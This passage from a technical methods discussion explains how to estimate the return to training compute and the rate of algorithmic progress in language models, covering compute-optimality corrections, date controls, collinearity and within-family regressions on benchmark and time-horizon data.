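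Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate of the return to compute. They note that developers often don't reveal which models are distilled, and that a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 could be partly distilled from another. Including the known distilled models made little difference to the average slope, which was 0.1625 capability units per natural-log unit of compute with them and 0.168 without. This is only mildly reassuring, because the first average comes from four model families and the second from three.

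**Synthetic data.** Many recent models are trained partly on text generated by other models. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter in the generating model, so a trillion tokens from a 405B model would take 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Developers seldom say how much synthetic text they used, so an analyst usually can't add this compute to a model's total, but can more realistically flag developers known to rely on synthetic text, such as Microsoft with its Phi models. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, Microsoft appears to use compute 60 times more efficiently than small developers, and some of that advantage may come from compute spent on other models.

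Public leaderboards contain many fine-tuned versions of the same base model. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 leaderboard entries come from just 211 base models, and each entry uses its base model's token count. Versions of one base model therefore have almost the same compute, so differences between their scores provide very little evidence about the return to compute. These versions also share whatever is unusual about the base model's recipe. A regression that treats the 770 entries as independent observations gives extra weight to popular base models and understates the uncertainty in its slope.

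The simplest remedy is to keep one entry per base model, preferably the original or the developer's own version. Choosing the highest-scoring version would favour base models with many versions, because more versions mean more chances of a high score by luck. Averaging the versions' scores avoids this bias.

### Adjusting for compute-optimality

Two models can use the same amount of training compute but differ in size, with the smaller one trained on more tokens. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) corrects for this by replacing each model's actual compute with its scaled compute, which is the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best division between parameters and tokens.

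The calculation uses Hoffmann's loss formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated its constants from 240 of Hoffmann's training runs, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. They found A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. All the decimals are worth keeping, since small changes in an exponent matter when N and D are this large.

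First, find the loss above the irreducible level E:

R = A/N^α + B/D^β

For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point the parameter term makes up β/(α + β) of R, and the data term makes up the rest. Solving for the cheapest model that reaches R gives

N* = (A(α + β)/(βR))^(1/α) and D* = (B(α + β)/(αR))^(1/β)

and scaled compute is 6 × N* × D*.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the parameter term is 0.173 and the data term is 0.032, so R is 0.205. Most of R comes from the model's small size, and training on more tokens would not reduce that part. Training a model with 34 billion parameters on 645 billion tokens would reach the same loss with the least compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

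| Llama 3.1 model | Raw compute (FLOP) | Scaled compute (FLOP) | Raw ÷ scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.5 |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 |

Raw compute therefore overstates how capable the smaller models are. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta deliberately trained them for much longer than is compute-optimal, because they then perform better than compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run.

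The opposite was true of some older large models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its 3 × 10^23 FLOP implies only about 290 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Its scaled compute is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the raw figure is too high. Hoffmann and colleagues designed Chinchilla to avoid this imbalance. In a sample that covers both periods, the correction lowers the compute figures for the largest early models and the smallest recent ones, so its overall effect on the slope is hard to predict.

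Meta reports MMLU-Pro scores of 48.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Llama 3.1 405B, a gain of 1.16 in natural log-odds after correcting for guessing. The slope is 0.68 per tenfold increase in raw compute but 0.48 per tenfold increase in scaled compute, because the adjustment widens the compute gap between the models from 53-fold to 272-fold. Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which lowers both slopes.

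The size of the correction is uncertain. Hoffmann's original parameters give 0.56 instead of 0.48. The underlying runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of what Llama 3.1 8B was trained on, and the formula assumes that Meta's data is as useful as DeepMind's was. The correction also requires a model's parameter and token counts, so it can't be applied to most closed models. Where both counts are available, it's best to report the slope with and without the correction.

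### A procedure

1. For each model, record the compute figure, its source, the method used, a confidence grade and whether it includes post-training. Delete any figure derived from benchmark scores.
2. Mark reasoning models, distilled models and heavy users of synthetic data. Reduce fine-tuned versions to one entry per base model.
3. Run the regression on all the remaining figures, then again without the speculative ones. Removing guesses also tends to remove the largest closed models, so a change in slope may come from the different sample rather than from errors in the guesses. To separate the two, keep the guessed models in and vary their compute within the stated intervals.
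4. Count the models that have a performance score but no compute figure, and list them by developer and release year. Losing 40 models spread across many developers is less worrying than losing 15 that include every recent model from OpenAI and Anthropic.

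## Separating compute from algorithmic progress with date controls

Newer models tend to have both more training compute and better training recipes, so a regression of performance on compute alone attributes the effect of both to compute. This error is omitted-variable bias, and a short formula gives its size. The usual remedy is a date control, which adds each model's release date to the regression as a proxy for recipe quality.

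### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a model's performance Y depends on its training compute C and its release date t, measured in years:

Y = a + k ln C + g t + e

Here k is the slope for a fixed recipe, g is the yearly recipe gain (how much performance improves each year without extra compute), and e covers everything else. Compute and date are also related to each other. A line through the same models, with date as the outcome, is

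t = c + d ln C + v

where d is how many years later a model came out, on average, for each extra natural-log unit of compute. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Y = (a + gc) + (k + gd) ln C + (e + gv)

An analyst who leaves out the date therefore estimates k + gd instead of k:

pooled slope = true slope + (yearly recipe gain) × (slope of date on log compute)

The pooled slope is unbiased if recipes don't improve (g = 0) or if compute is unrelated to date (d = 0). If recipes improve and newer models tend to use more compute, g and d are both positive and the slope is too steep. If recipes improve but the sample consists of large older models and small newer ones, d is negative and the slope is too shallow.

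The formula reproduces the result of an earlier example, in which the true exponent was 0.5, compute quadrupled every year, and better recipes had the same effect as a further doubling of compute each year. The yearly recipe gain in natural-log performance is 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35. Every model lies exactly on the compute trend, so d is 1/ln 4 = 0.72 years. The bias is 0.35 × 0.72 = 0.25, and adding it to the true exponent gives the pooled exponent of 0.75.

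Real samples contain small models from every year, which weakens the link between compute and date. If date explained only half the variation in log compute, with the same yearly growth, d would fall to 0.36 and the pooled exponent to about 0.63. The bias therefore depends on the sample and is usually larger for frontier models, whose compute rises steadily with time.

### One capability score, several slopes

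The team that built the capability score from 38 benchmarks also used it to estimate k in several ways, which makes the bias unusually easy to see. The slopes below are in capability units per natural-log unit of training compute.

Ho and colleagues pooled all the models with compute estimates and got a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). At that rate, ten times the compute adds 0.51 units, or about 11 months of progress at the frontier (here, models that set a capability record at release).

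Slopes were lower within model families, where the training recipe barely changes. They were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which was left out of the main analysis because of distillation, had a slope of 0.15.

They also ran a regression with a linear date term. It gave a recipe gain of 0.37 units a year (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46) and a 20-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability (7 to 40). The paper gives no k for this regression, but the two figures imply one: 0.37/ln 20 is about 0.12. Rounding in the published numbers allows anything from 0.11 to 0.14. (The equation as printed has no constant term, but the fit must have included one. Without it, k would have to be around 0.03 to give GPT-4's score.)

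If the pooled regression used the same models, we can use the formula to estimate how far apart their release dates were. Dividing the 0.10 gap between the two slopes by the recipe gain of 0.37 gives a d of about 0.26 years. Models with ten times the compute came out about seven months later on average.

The pooled interval is narrow but excludes both the family average and the slope with a date term. The interval allows only for variation between similar samples, which would all share the same bias. Adding similar models would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that pooling probably makes k too high.

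The family estimates are weak evidence of how large the bias is. Each comes from four models, and Llama 2's slope lies inside the pooled interval. Llama 3.1 pulls the average down, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why its slope was so low. One possible reason is that Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training.

### From the slope to the efficiency gain

The same k also determines how fast algorithms appear to improve. Better training methods add g capability units per year. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would require exp(g/k) times as much compute, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by that factor each year.

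For the pooled and family estimates, Ho and colleagues first subtracted k ln C from each model's capability, then measured how fast the remainder rose among the models that set capability records. A smaller k leaves a larger remainder to attribute to recipes, so g rises as k falls. The smaller k and larger g both increase exp(g/k).

| Source of k | k | Recipe gain per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | Contribution of compute per year | Total per year |
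|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Llama families | 0.168 | 0.297 | about 6× (1 to 50) | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Linear date term | about 0.12 | 0.37 | about 20× (7 to 40) | 0.17 | 0.54 |

In the table, the contribution of compute is k × ln 4.1, where 4.1 is Epoch AI's estimate of the factor by which the compute of notable models grew each year. If k fell from 0.22 to 0.12 and the recipe gain stayed at 0.21, the yearly efficiency gain would rise from about 2.7-fold to only about 6-fold. The larger recipe gain accounts for the rest of the increase to 20-fold.

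The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation for models that had the best recipe at release, meaning the highest capability after subtracting k ln C. The yearly gain rose from 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold with the pooled slope, and from 6-fold to 9-fold with the family average. This frontier is more sensitive to errors in the compute figures, because underestimating a model's compute makes its recipe look better than it is.

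### Why date and compute are hard to separate

The three totals in the table are almost the same, and all are close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the capability frontier. But compute accounts for about 60% of the total in the first row and about a third in the last. The data determine the sum of the two contributions much better than the split between them.

This problem is called collinearity. If compute grew at the same rate every year and every model lay on the trend, any k could fit the data equally well with a suitable g. Estimating k and g separately requires models that depart from the trend.

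When a regression of performance on log compute includes a linear date control, the compute slope comes from comparing models that used more compute than was typical for their date with models that used less. Regressing performance and log compute separately on date, then regressing the performance residuals on the compute residuals, gives the same slope.

The more closely compute follows date, the less variation remains for this comparison. With the same scatter around the fitted line, the standard error of k is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between date and log compute. Compared with no correlation, a correlation of 0.6 makes the standard error 1.25 times as large, 0.9 makes it 2.3 times as large, and 0.99 makes it 7.1 times as large. Errors in k and g also tend to go in opposite directions, so when the estimated return to compute is too low, the estimated rate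 of algorithmic progress is usually too high.

A date control also increases the bias caused by errors in the compute figures. Suppose the recorded base-10 log of compute has a variance of 1, of which 0.09 is random error (a standard deviation of 0.3, as for Epoch AI's "confident" grade). The error lowers the pooled slope by 9%. If date has a correlation of 0.8 with log compute, controlling for it removes 64% of the variance but none of the error. Error then makes up a quarter of the remaining 0.36, so it lowers the slope by 25%. The slope of 0.12 could be too low partly for this reason.

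Release date strongly predicts performance in other data too. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main common ability behind AI benchmark scores. The paper notes that its later models tended to be larger, so some of that half could be due to compute.

### Comparing models of equal capability

It's possible to estimate efficiency gains without estimating k. Ho and colleagues took the models in a narrow band of capability, 0.3 units wide, and found the earliest one with a compute figure. Among the later models in the band, they kept those that used less compute than any before them. If there were at least three, they fitted a line to log compute over time.

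In the ten bands with enough models, the yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The two largest estimates, 400-fold and 300-fold, came from bands that overlap by two-thirds of their width, so they are not independent evidence of very fast progress.

Lines through so few points can be extremely steep when the models came out close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from this pair to a full year gives a 5^12-fold gain in compute efficiency, or about 240 million times.

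Ho and colleagues also reversed the comparison and measured g directly from capability gains among models with nearly equal compute. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, close to the 0.37 from the date regression. However, this method follows the best models at each level of compute, while the regression averages over all models.

The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* applied a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025, using a different index of capability. It tracked how the least compute needed to reach each capability threshold fell over time. The yearly falls ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold and an average of 57-fold when weighted by the author's judgement of each threshold. In the comments, a critic suggested that the high figures were due to two models with unusually large amounts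 of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Excluding them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

According to the post, this method measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once some model has it. Later developers can distil the leading models or train on their outputs. A leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so the result is a poor guide to how much that developer gains from a better training recipe.

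### The earlier estimate from perplexity

Before the capability score existed, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two using perplexity, the exponential of a model's loss. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on three standard collections of text. Their main equation adds a date to both terms of Hoffmann's loss formula and leaves out the irreducible loss:

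L = (A/N^α) × exp(−α_y t) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_y t)

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The variable t is the publication date in years. The coefficients α_y and β_y measure how fast each term shrinks as recipes improve, with model size and data held constant.

The rate of efficiency gain is again a date coefficient divided by a scaling exponent. For the data term, the paper estimates a scaling exponent of β = 0.030 and a date coefficient of β_y = 0.038, so the data needed for a given value of this term halves every (0.030/0.038) × ln 2 = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The other date coefficient was close to zero. For compute as a whole, the preferred version of the model gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining many versions of the model gave a central estimate of 7.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7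 to 22.5 months. The paper's headline figure is about eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain each year.

Collinearity also appears within this model. Neither date coefficient was statistically significant at the 5% level. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the model to 1,000 random resamples of the data, one coefficient was usually high when the other was low, but their sum was positive in 95% of the resamples. The data showed that recipes had improved, but not whether this reduced the need for parameters or for data. The researchers also acknowledge that better algorithms and larger scale often arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

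The estimate depended on nearly all of the data. Restricting the sample to the 127 non-transformer models gave a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the halving time. A negative halving time means that efficiency was getting worse, so this subset could not show whether efficiency was improving or declining.

Direct comparisons between models gave slower progress than the regression. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, a gain of about 2-fold per year. For a later reference model, it halved every 16.6 months, or about 1.7-fold per year. Extending the regression's rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of 22,000-fold, but no two models in the data show a gain that large.

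### Recipe differences within a year

A date control adjusts for the average recipe at a given time, but developers' recipes differ at any one time. In a critique of the perplexity study, Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that these differences create a second omitted-variable problem. He worked it out for the amount of training data, and the same algebra applies to compute:

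slope with a date control = true slope × (1 + s)

The quality of a recipe is measured as the natural log of the compute multiplier it is worth. s is the slope from regressing recipe quality on log compute after removing the date trend from both.

The sign of s is uncertain. Developers with the most compute may also have the best researchers, which would make s positive and the estimated slope too steep. But a developer with a better recipe may need less compute to compete, which would make s negative. Small distilled models also lower s, because their compute figures are usually too low.

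A modestly negative s would reconcile two of the slopes on the capability scale. If s were −0.3, a date-controlled slope of 0.12 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.17, which matches the Llama average. Models with ten times the compute of their contemporaries would then have recipes about half as efficient, and the estimate of a 20-fold yearly efficiency gain would be too high.

Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the perplexity study, with the true rate of progress in data efficiency set at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between recipe quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much recipes vary.

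He also roughly estimated the actual bias. Controlled experiments put the data exponent at about 0.37, while the perplexity study found about 0.04. If the whole difference came from selection and the date coefficient were correct, the study would overstate algorithmic progress ninefold.

That is probably too pessimistic. Leaving out the irreducible floor, as the perplexity model does, can lower an exponent considerably, but it also lowers the date coefficient, so their ratio may hardly change. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that adding a floor made little difference to their halving times. It also made little difference to their exponents, which counts against this explanation, but the floor is hard to estimate from their data.

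In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the study called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still put his best guess for current progress, including post-training, at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Linear trends, period dummies and interactions

Analysts can enter the date in several ways, and each assumes something different about how recipes improve.

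A **linear trend**, the form used so far, assumes that recipe improvements add the same amount to performance every year, for models of every size. It needs only one coefficient, so it is practical for small samples.

Progress may not have been that steady. When Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate at the capability frontier to change once, it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024 in the best fit. This is weak evidence, because their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. Even a real acceleration would bias k only if compute had also departed from its straight trend at the same time, for example by growing faster after 2024.

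A straight trend that fits well doesn't show that recipes improve independently of compute. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which also need compute. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, recipes eventually improve at a constant rate, and the regression attributes that improvement to the passage of time. Under their model, slower growth in compute would also reduce the date coefficient, so an analyst can't assume g will stay the same in a slowdown.

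The trend over time also depends on the benchmark used to estimate it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the highest scores that models typically reach at each level of pretraining compute, then checked the curves against later models. The old curves still fit closely on four of six tasks, but the upper limit in mathematical reasoning kept rising. If the gain from better training recipes on one benchmark is used to correct the compute slope on another, the correction could therefore be far too large or too small.

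A **period dummy** is a variable equal to 1 for models released in a particular quarter or year and 0 for the rest. Mertens and colleagues used such dummies for publication dates. Including them gives each period its own constant, so the slope comes only from comparing models released in the same period. This allows recipes to improve suddenly, slowly or not at all between periods.

However, period dummies treat recipes as constant within each period. If efficiency improves 20-fold a year, a model from the end of a half-year period has a 4.5-fold advantage over one from the start, and with yearly periods the advantage is almost 20-fold. Shorter periods reduce the problem but leave fewer models to compare in each, and a period with a single model contributes nothing to the slope. If there are enough models, adding a linear time trend alongside the dummies can remove much of the remaining bias.

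**Interactions.** An interaction lets the slope itself change over time:

Y = a + k ln C + g t + h × t × ln C

The slope at date t is now k + h t, and the yearly recipe gain at compute C is g + h ln C. A positive h means that newer recipes make better use of large amounts of compute. If C is measured in FLOP, g is the yearly recipe gain for a model trained with a single operation. Measuring compute relative to a familiar level, such as 10^24 FLOP, makes g the gain at that level. Similarly, measuring dates relative to the middle of the sample makes k the slope at a typical date.

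Some experimental evidence supports including this term. In the revised version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, at the compute levels typical of notable models in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing compute better between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

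*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* converts both kinds of evidence into yearly rates. The perplexity study implies a 2.7-fold gain each year, while the scale-independent improvements alone imply about 1.09-fold. Much of what appears in a date trend as better training methods could therefore come from using more compute with a method that scales well.

The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with the same recipe and increasing compute. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. These calculations extrapolate far beyond the underlying experiments, which Epoch AI notes used at most 10^18 FLOP. They also matter less for a sample of only recent transformers.

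Released models provide little evidence about h. Estimating it requires both small and large models from early and late dates, but no early model was trained with as much compute as today's largest models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested versions of their model in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out data about as well as the version with constant exponents, with R² values of 0.88 to 0.91 against about 0.91. Ho and colleagues had too few frontier models at different scales to test this on the capability score.

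*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per natural-log unit of compute, and assumes the same figure for the return to better algorithms. It lists efficiency measurements at several scales as data still needed to check that assumption. With an ordinary sample of released models, an analyst can fit one model with a linear date trend and another with period dummies, then report the compute slope from each, along with the correlation between date and log compute. An interaction between date and log compute is worth adding only if the sample has a wide range of compute at both ends of the period.

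## Comparing models within families and developers

Controlling for release date does not remove recipe differences between models released at the same time. Comparing models within a family removes most of these differences, because the developer trains several sizes with nearly the same recipe. A regression can make this comparison with family fixed effects, which give each family its own constant, so the slope is estimated only from differences between members of the same family.

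### Subtracting the family average

Take two invented families of three models each. The table gives base-10 logs of training compute in FLOP and of time horizon in minutes.

| Model | Log compute | Log horizon | Compute minus family average | Horizon minus family average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small | 22 | 0.0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A medium | 23 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A large | 24 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B small | 23 | 1.1 | −1 | −0.5 |
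| B medium | 24 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B large | 25 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Within each family, the exponent is 0.5. Family B has a better recipe, which makes its horizons four times as long as A's at the same compute. A single line fitted to all six models has a steeper slope of 0.66, because B has both the better recipe and more compute. The families coincide in the last two columns, and a line fitted to those numbers has a slope of 0.5. A regression with a dummy variable for each family gives exactly the same slope.

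In practice, slopes usually differ between families. The shared slope is then a weighted average of the family slopes, and each family's weight is the sum of its models' squared deviations from the family mean in log compute. Three models evenly spaced in log compute over a 10,000-fold range get four times the weight of three spaced evenly over a 100-fold range. A family with only one model gets no weight because its deviation is zero.

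Family constants can account for large differences between model families. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's 72B model is competitive with Meta's Llama 3 405B, which took about five times as much compute to train, based on parameter and token counts. A pooled regression would treat this pair as evidence that compute hardly matters, whereas a regression with family constants would attribute the smaller model's comparable performance to differences in training recipes.

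### Recipe differences inside a family

Fixed effects can't correct for anything that differs between the small and large members of a family. Distillation is the most common example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says Alibaba trained six smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, then adjusted the smaller models' probabilities to match those of its 32B or 235B model. This makes the small models better than expected from their own compute, so the slope within the family is too shallow. If distillation lengthened the smallest model's horizon by about 60% in both invented families, the estimated exponent would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

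The training data can differ as well. For Qwen2, Alibaba trained the 0.5B model on 12 trillion tokens and the larger dense models on a cleaner set of 7 trillion. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says that the bigger dataset brought no significant improvement. If so, the extra tokens raised the 0.5B model's compute without raising its performance. They narrow the compute gap between the 0.5B and 72B models from 144-fold to 84-fold, which makes the slope between them 12% steeper.

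Even when the models in a family share identical data, their slope can mislead, because developers who scale up usually increase both parameters and data. All three Llama 3.1 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so they differ in compute only because they differ in size, and their slope measures the return to adding parameters alone. In Hoffmann's loss formula, the part of the loss that depends on data is the same for all three, but it makes up 15% of the reducible loss for the 8B model and 42% for the 405B model. Returns to size alone should therefore diminish towards the top of the family, even if returns to compute as a whole do not.

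### Developer effects need a date control

Many developers release only one or two models at a time, so an analyst may fit a separate constant for each developer rather than for each family. This controls for lasting differences between developers, such as better engineers or better data, but not for each developer's progress over time.

Suppose the same company made both invented families, one after the other. A developer constant would subtract the same average from all six models, so the slope would again be 0.66. The omitted-variable problem would remain within a single company, because its newer models have both more compute and a better recipe.

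Mertens and colleagues combined developer effects with period dummies in their MMLU-Pro regression, which still assumes that every developer improves at the same pace. If one developer improves faster than the others while also increasing its compute faster, the estimated compute slope includes some of that developer's progress. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed developer effect misses innovations that come and go, but they had too few models to let the effects change over time.

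### Time horizons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill and colleagues used the family method to estimate an exponent for time horizons. They chose Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 because both come in several sizes and, in their judgement, involve little distillation or variation in data quality. They regressed the log of the 50% time horizon on the log of training compute, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, and one slope for all 30 data points. The slope is the scaling exponent, whatever the base of the logs.

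The single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation left after fitting the constants (partial R² = 0.906). However, horizons levelled off for the models with the most compute. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that the fixed datasets were the cause, so they used Hoffmann's formula to adjust the compute figures for compute-optimality, which raised the partial R² to 0.949. They give the exponent as about 0.454.

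That exponent appears to belong to the adjusted fit, because their estimate of algorithmic progress uses the exponent from that fit. This matters because models in the same family can differ much more in adjusted compute than in raw compute. Qwen 2.5's 72B model took 144 times as much raw compute as the 0.5B model, but about 4,000 times as much adjusted compute (using the re-estimated constants from Besiroglu and colleagues). For Llama 3.1, as calculated earlier, the gap widens from 53-fold to 272-fold. On a log scale, these gaps grow by factors of about 1.7 and 1.4, so an exponent of 0.454 on adjusted compute would be about 0.64 to 0.76 on raw compute. The raw figure is higher because the small models were trained on so much data that adding parameters is an unusually good use of compute.

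Some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve that lets the exponent change with compute had a partial R² of 0.972, and its exponent fell as compute rose. Whitfill and colleagues treat this as weak evidence of diminishing returns.

The 30 points are also less informative than their number suggests. They represent at most ten models, since Qwen 2.5 comes in seven open sizes and Llama 3.1 in three. Whitfill and colleagues measured Llama's horizons directly and left the smallest Qwen model out of one benchmark, GPQA. Seven Qwen models on four benchmarks, minus that exclusion, would give 27 points, and the three Llama models would bring the total to 30. If that is the breakdown, Qwen has about nine-tenths of the weight in the shared slope, and the fit is weak evidence that the two families have the same exponent. Whitfill and colleagues also call the evidence indecisive, because it comes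 from only two families.

### Horizons inferred from benchmark scores

Most of the horizons in this regression are inferred from ordinary benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The method assumes that a model's odds of success fall as tasks get longer, at a rate set by a parameter β. Given how long each task takes a human, it then finds the horizon that would produce the model's overall score.

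One overall score can't determine both the horizon and β, so METR sets β to 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own tasks. At that value, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. For a benchmark with no guessing and tasks that all take the same time t, the horizon h for a score s is

ln h = ln t + (ln 2/β) × ln(s/(1 − s))

The estimated exponent is then the slope, in natural log-odds per natural-log unit of compute, multiplied by ln 2/β, which is 1.16 here. If the true β were 1.2, the correct exponent would be half this estimate. The estimate depends less on β when a benchmark's tasks vary widely in length, but the assumption still affects the slope.

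METR tested the shortcut where it had results for individual tasks. On its own tasks, the inferred horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where the true β is much higher than 0.6, the shortcut made horizons rise too steeply over time. The same error would make an exponent on compute too large.

Direct measurement isn't very precise either. METR (2026) puts the error bars on its horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, though somewhat narrower for comparisons between models. Whitfill and colleagues say they measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does. Horizons also differ between domains, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Separate constants for each benchmark remove such differences in level, but they can't correct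 an error in the slope caused by a wrong β.

### Algorithmic progress and a compute slowdown

Rearranging the earlier growth equation shows how fast recipe efficiency A has improved:

growth of ln A = (growth of ln Y)/b − growth of ln C

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and b is the fixed-recipe exponent. Whitfill and colleagues took both growth rates from METR's non-Chinese models with compute estimates. They got 1.265 natural-log units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. Recipes therefore became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a range from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

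The interval is lopsided because the exponent, b, is in the denominator. If horizons double every seven months, which is METR's long-run estimate, ln Y grows by 1.19 a year. Dividing this by the estimated b of 0.454 gives 2.62, so the published result implies that compute grew by about 1.35 log units, or 3.9-fold, a year. With those growth rates fixed, the bottom of the interval corresponds to a b of 0.59 and the top to a b of 0.24.

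The main purpose of the regression was to test Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown, in which recipe improvements depend on experimental compute:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ/A^φ

Here E is experimental compute, λ is the return to it, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as recipes improve. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. This makes the growth of ln A equal to λ/φ times the growth of ln E. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, the result is

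growth of ln Y = b × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of ln compute

In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending moves the projected date of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033.

For this forecast, Whitfill and colleagues divide past horizon growth by past compute growth and apply the same ratio to the future. This requires b to stay constant, but they don't need to know its value, so the forecast doesn't use 0.454. The flattening at the top of the two families is therefore a bigger problem for the forecast than an error in the average slope.

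The model also assumes that compute is the only input to research, which excludes the possibility that AI researchers greatly speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. In a version that includes human researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The regression without controls

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fitted METR's 50% time horizons to Epoch AI's compute estimates across several generations of models. The fit included no family constants or date control, and it gave an exponent of 0.694 with an R² of 0.73.

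The author warned that the line also includes an unknown amount of algorithmic progress. Compute figures were missing for OpenAI's o1 and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4 models, and METR had no horizons for Grok or Llama. Release date predicted horizons better than compute did. A commenter suggested that this was partly because METR had mostly tested frontier models, and that compute would be a better predictor if the sample included models of all sizes.

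The author later refitted the line to GPT models alone and got a slope of 0.509. This restriction is like adding a developer effect without controlling for date, so improvements in OpenAI's recipes could still make the slope too steep. The fit also uses only four points. In a later reply, someone who appears to be the author wrote that the data are "no longer" relevant, because horizons began rising faster with reasoning models, whose compute Epoch AI often can't estimate accurately.

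Better recipes could explain the whole gap between 0.694 and 0.454. If recipes improved 3.5-fold a year, they would add 0.454 × 1.265 = 0.57 to the natural log of the horizon each year. They would then produce the gap of 0.24 if models with ten times the compute were about a year newer on average. That is plausible, since such models would be 20 months newer if every model lay on a trend of fourfold compute growth a year.

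But the gap of 0.24 does not measure how much algorithmic progress inflates an uncontrolled slope, because the two regressions differ in more than their controls. The forum post used raw compute, and on raw compute the exponent within the two families might be about as high as 0.694. The adjusted figure is the right comparison only if METR's models all had a similar balance between parameters and data. Whitfill and colleagues think this balance varied less in METR's sample than in Llama 3.1, but GPT-3, which had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, suggests that it still varied.

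### One slope or many

Two families are too few to show how much scaling exponents vary. The practice of combining many families in one analysis goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which covered 77 pretrained models from 21 families. The paper condensed eight benchmarks into a few combined scores, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, this score rose linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9.

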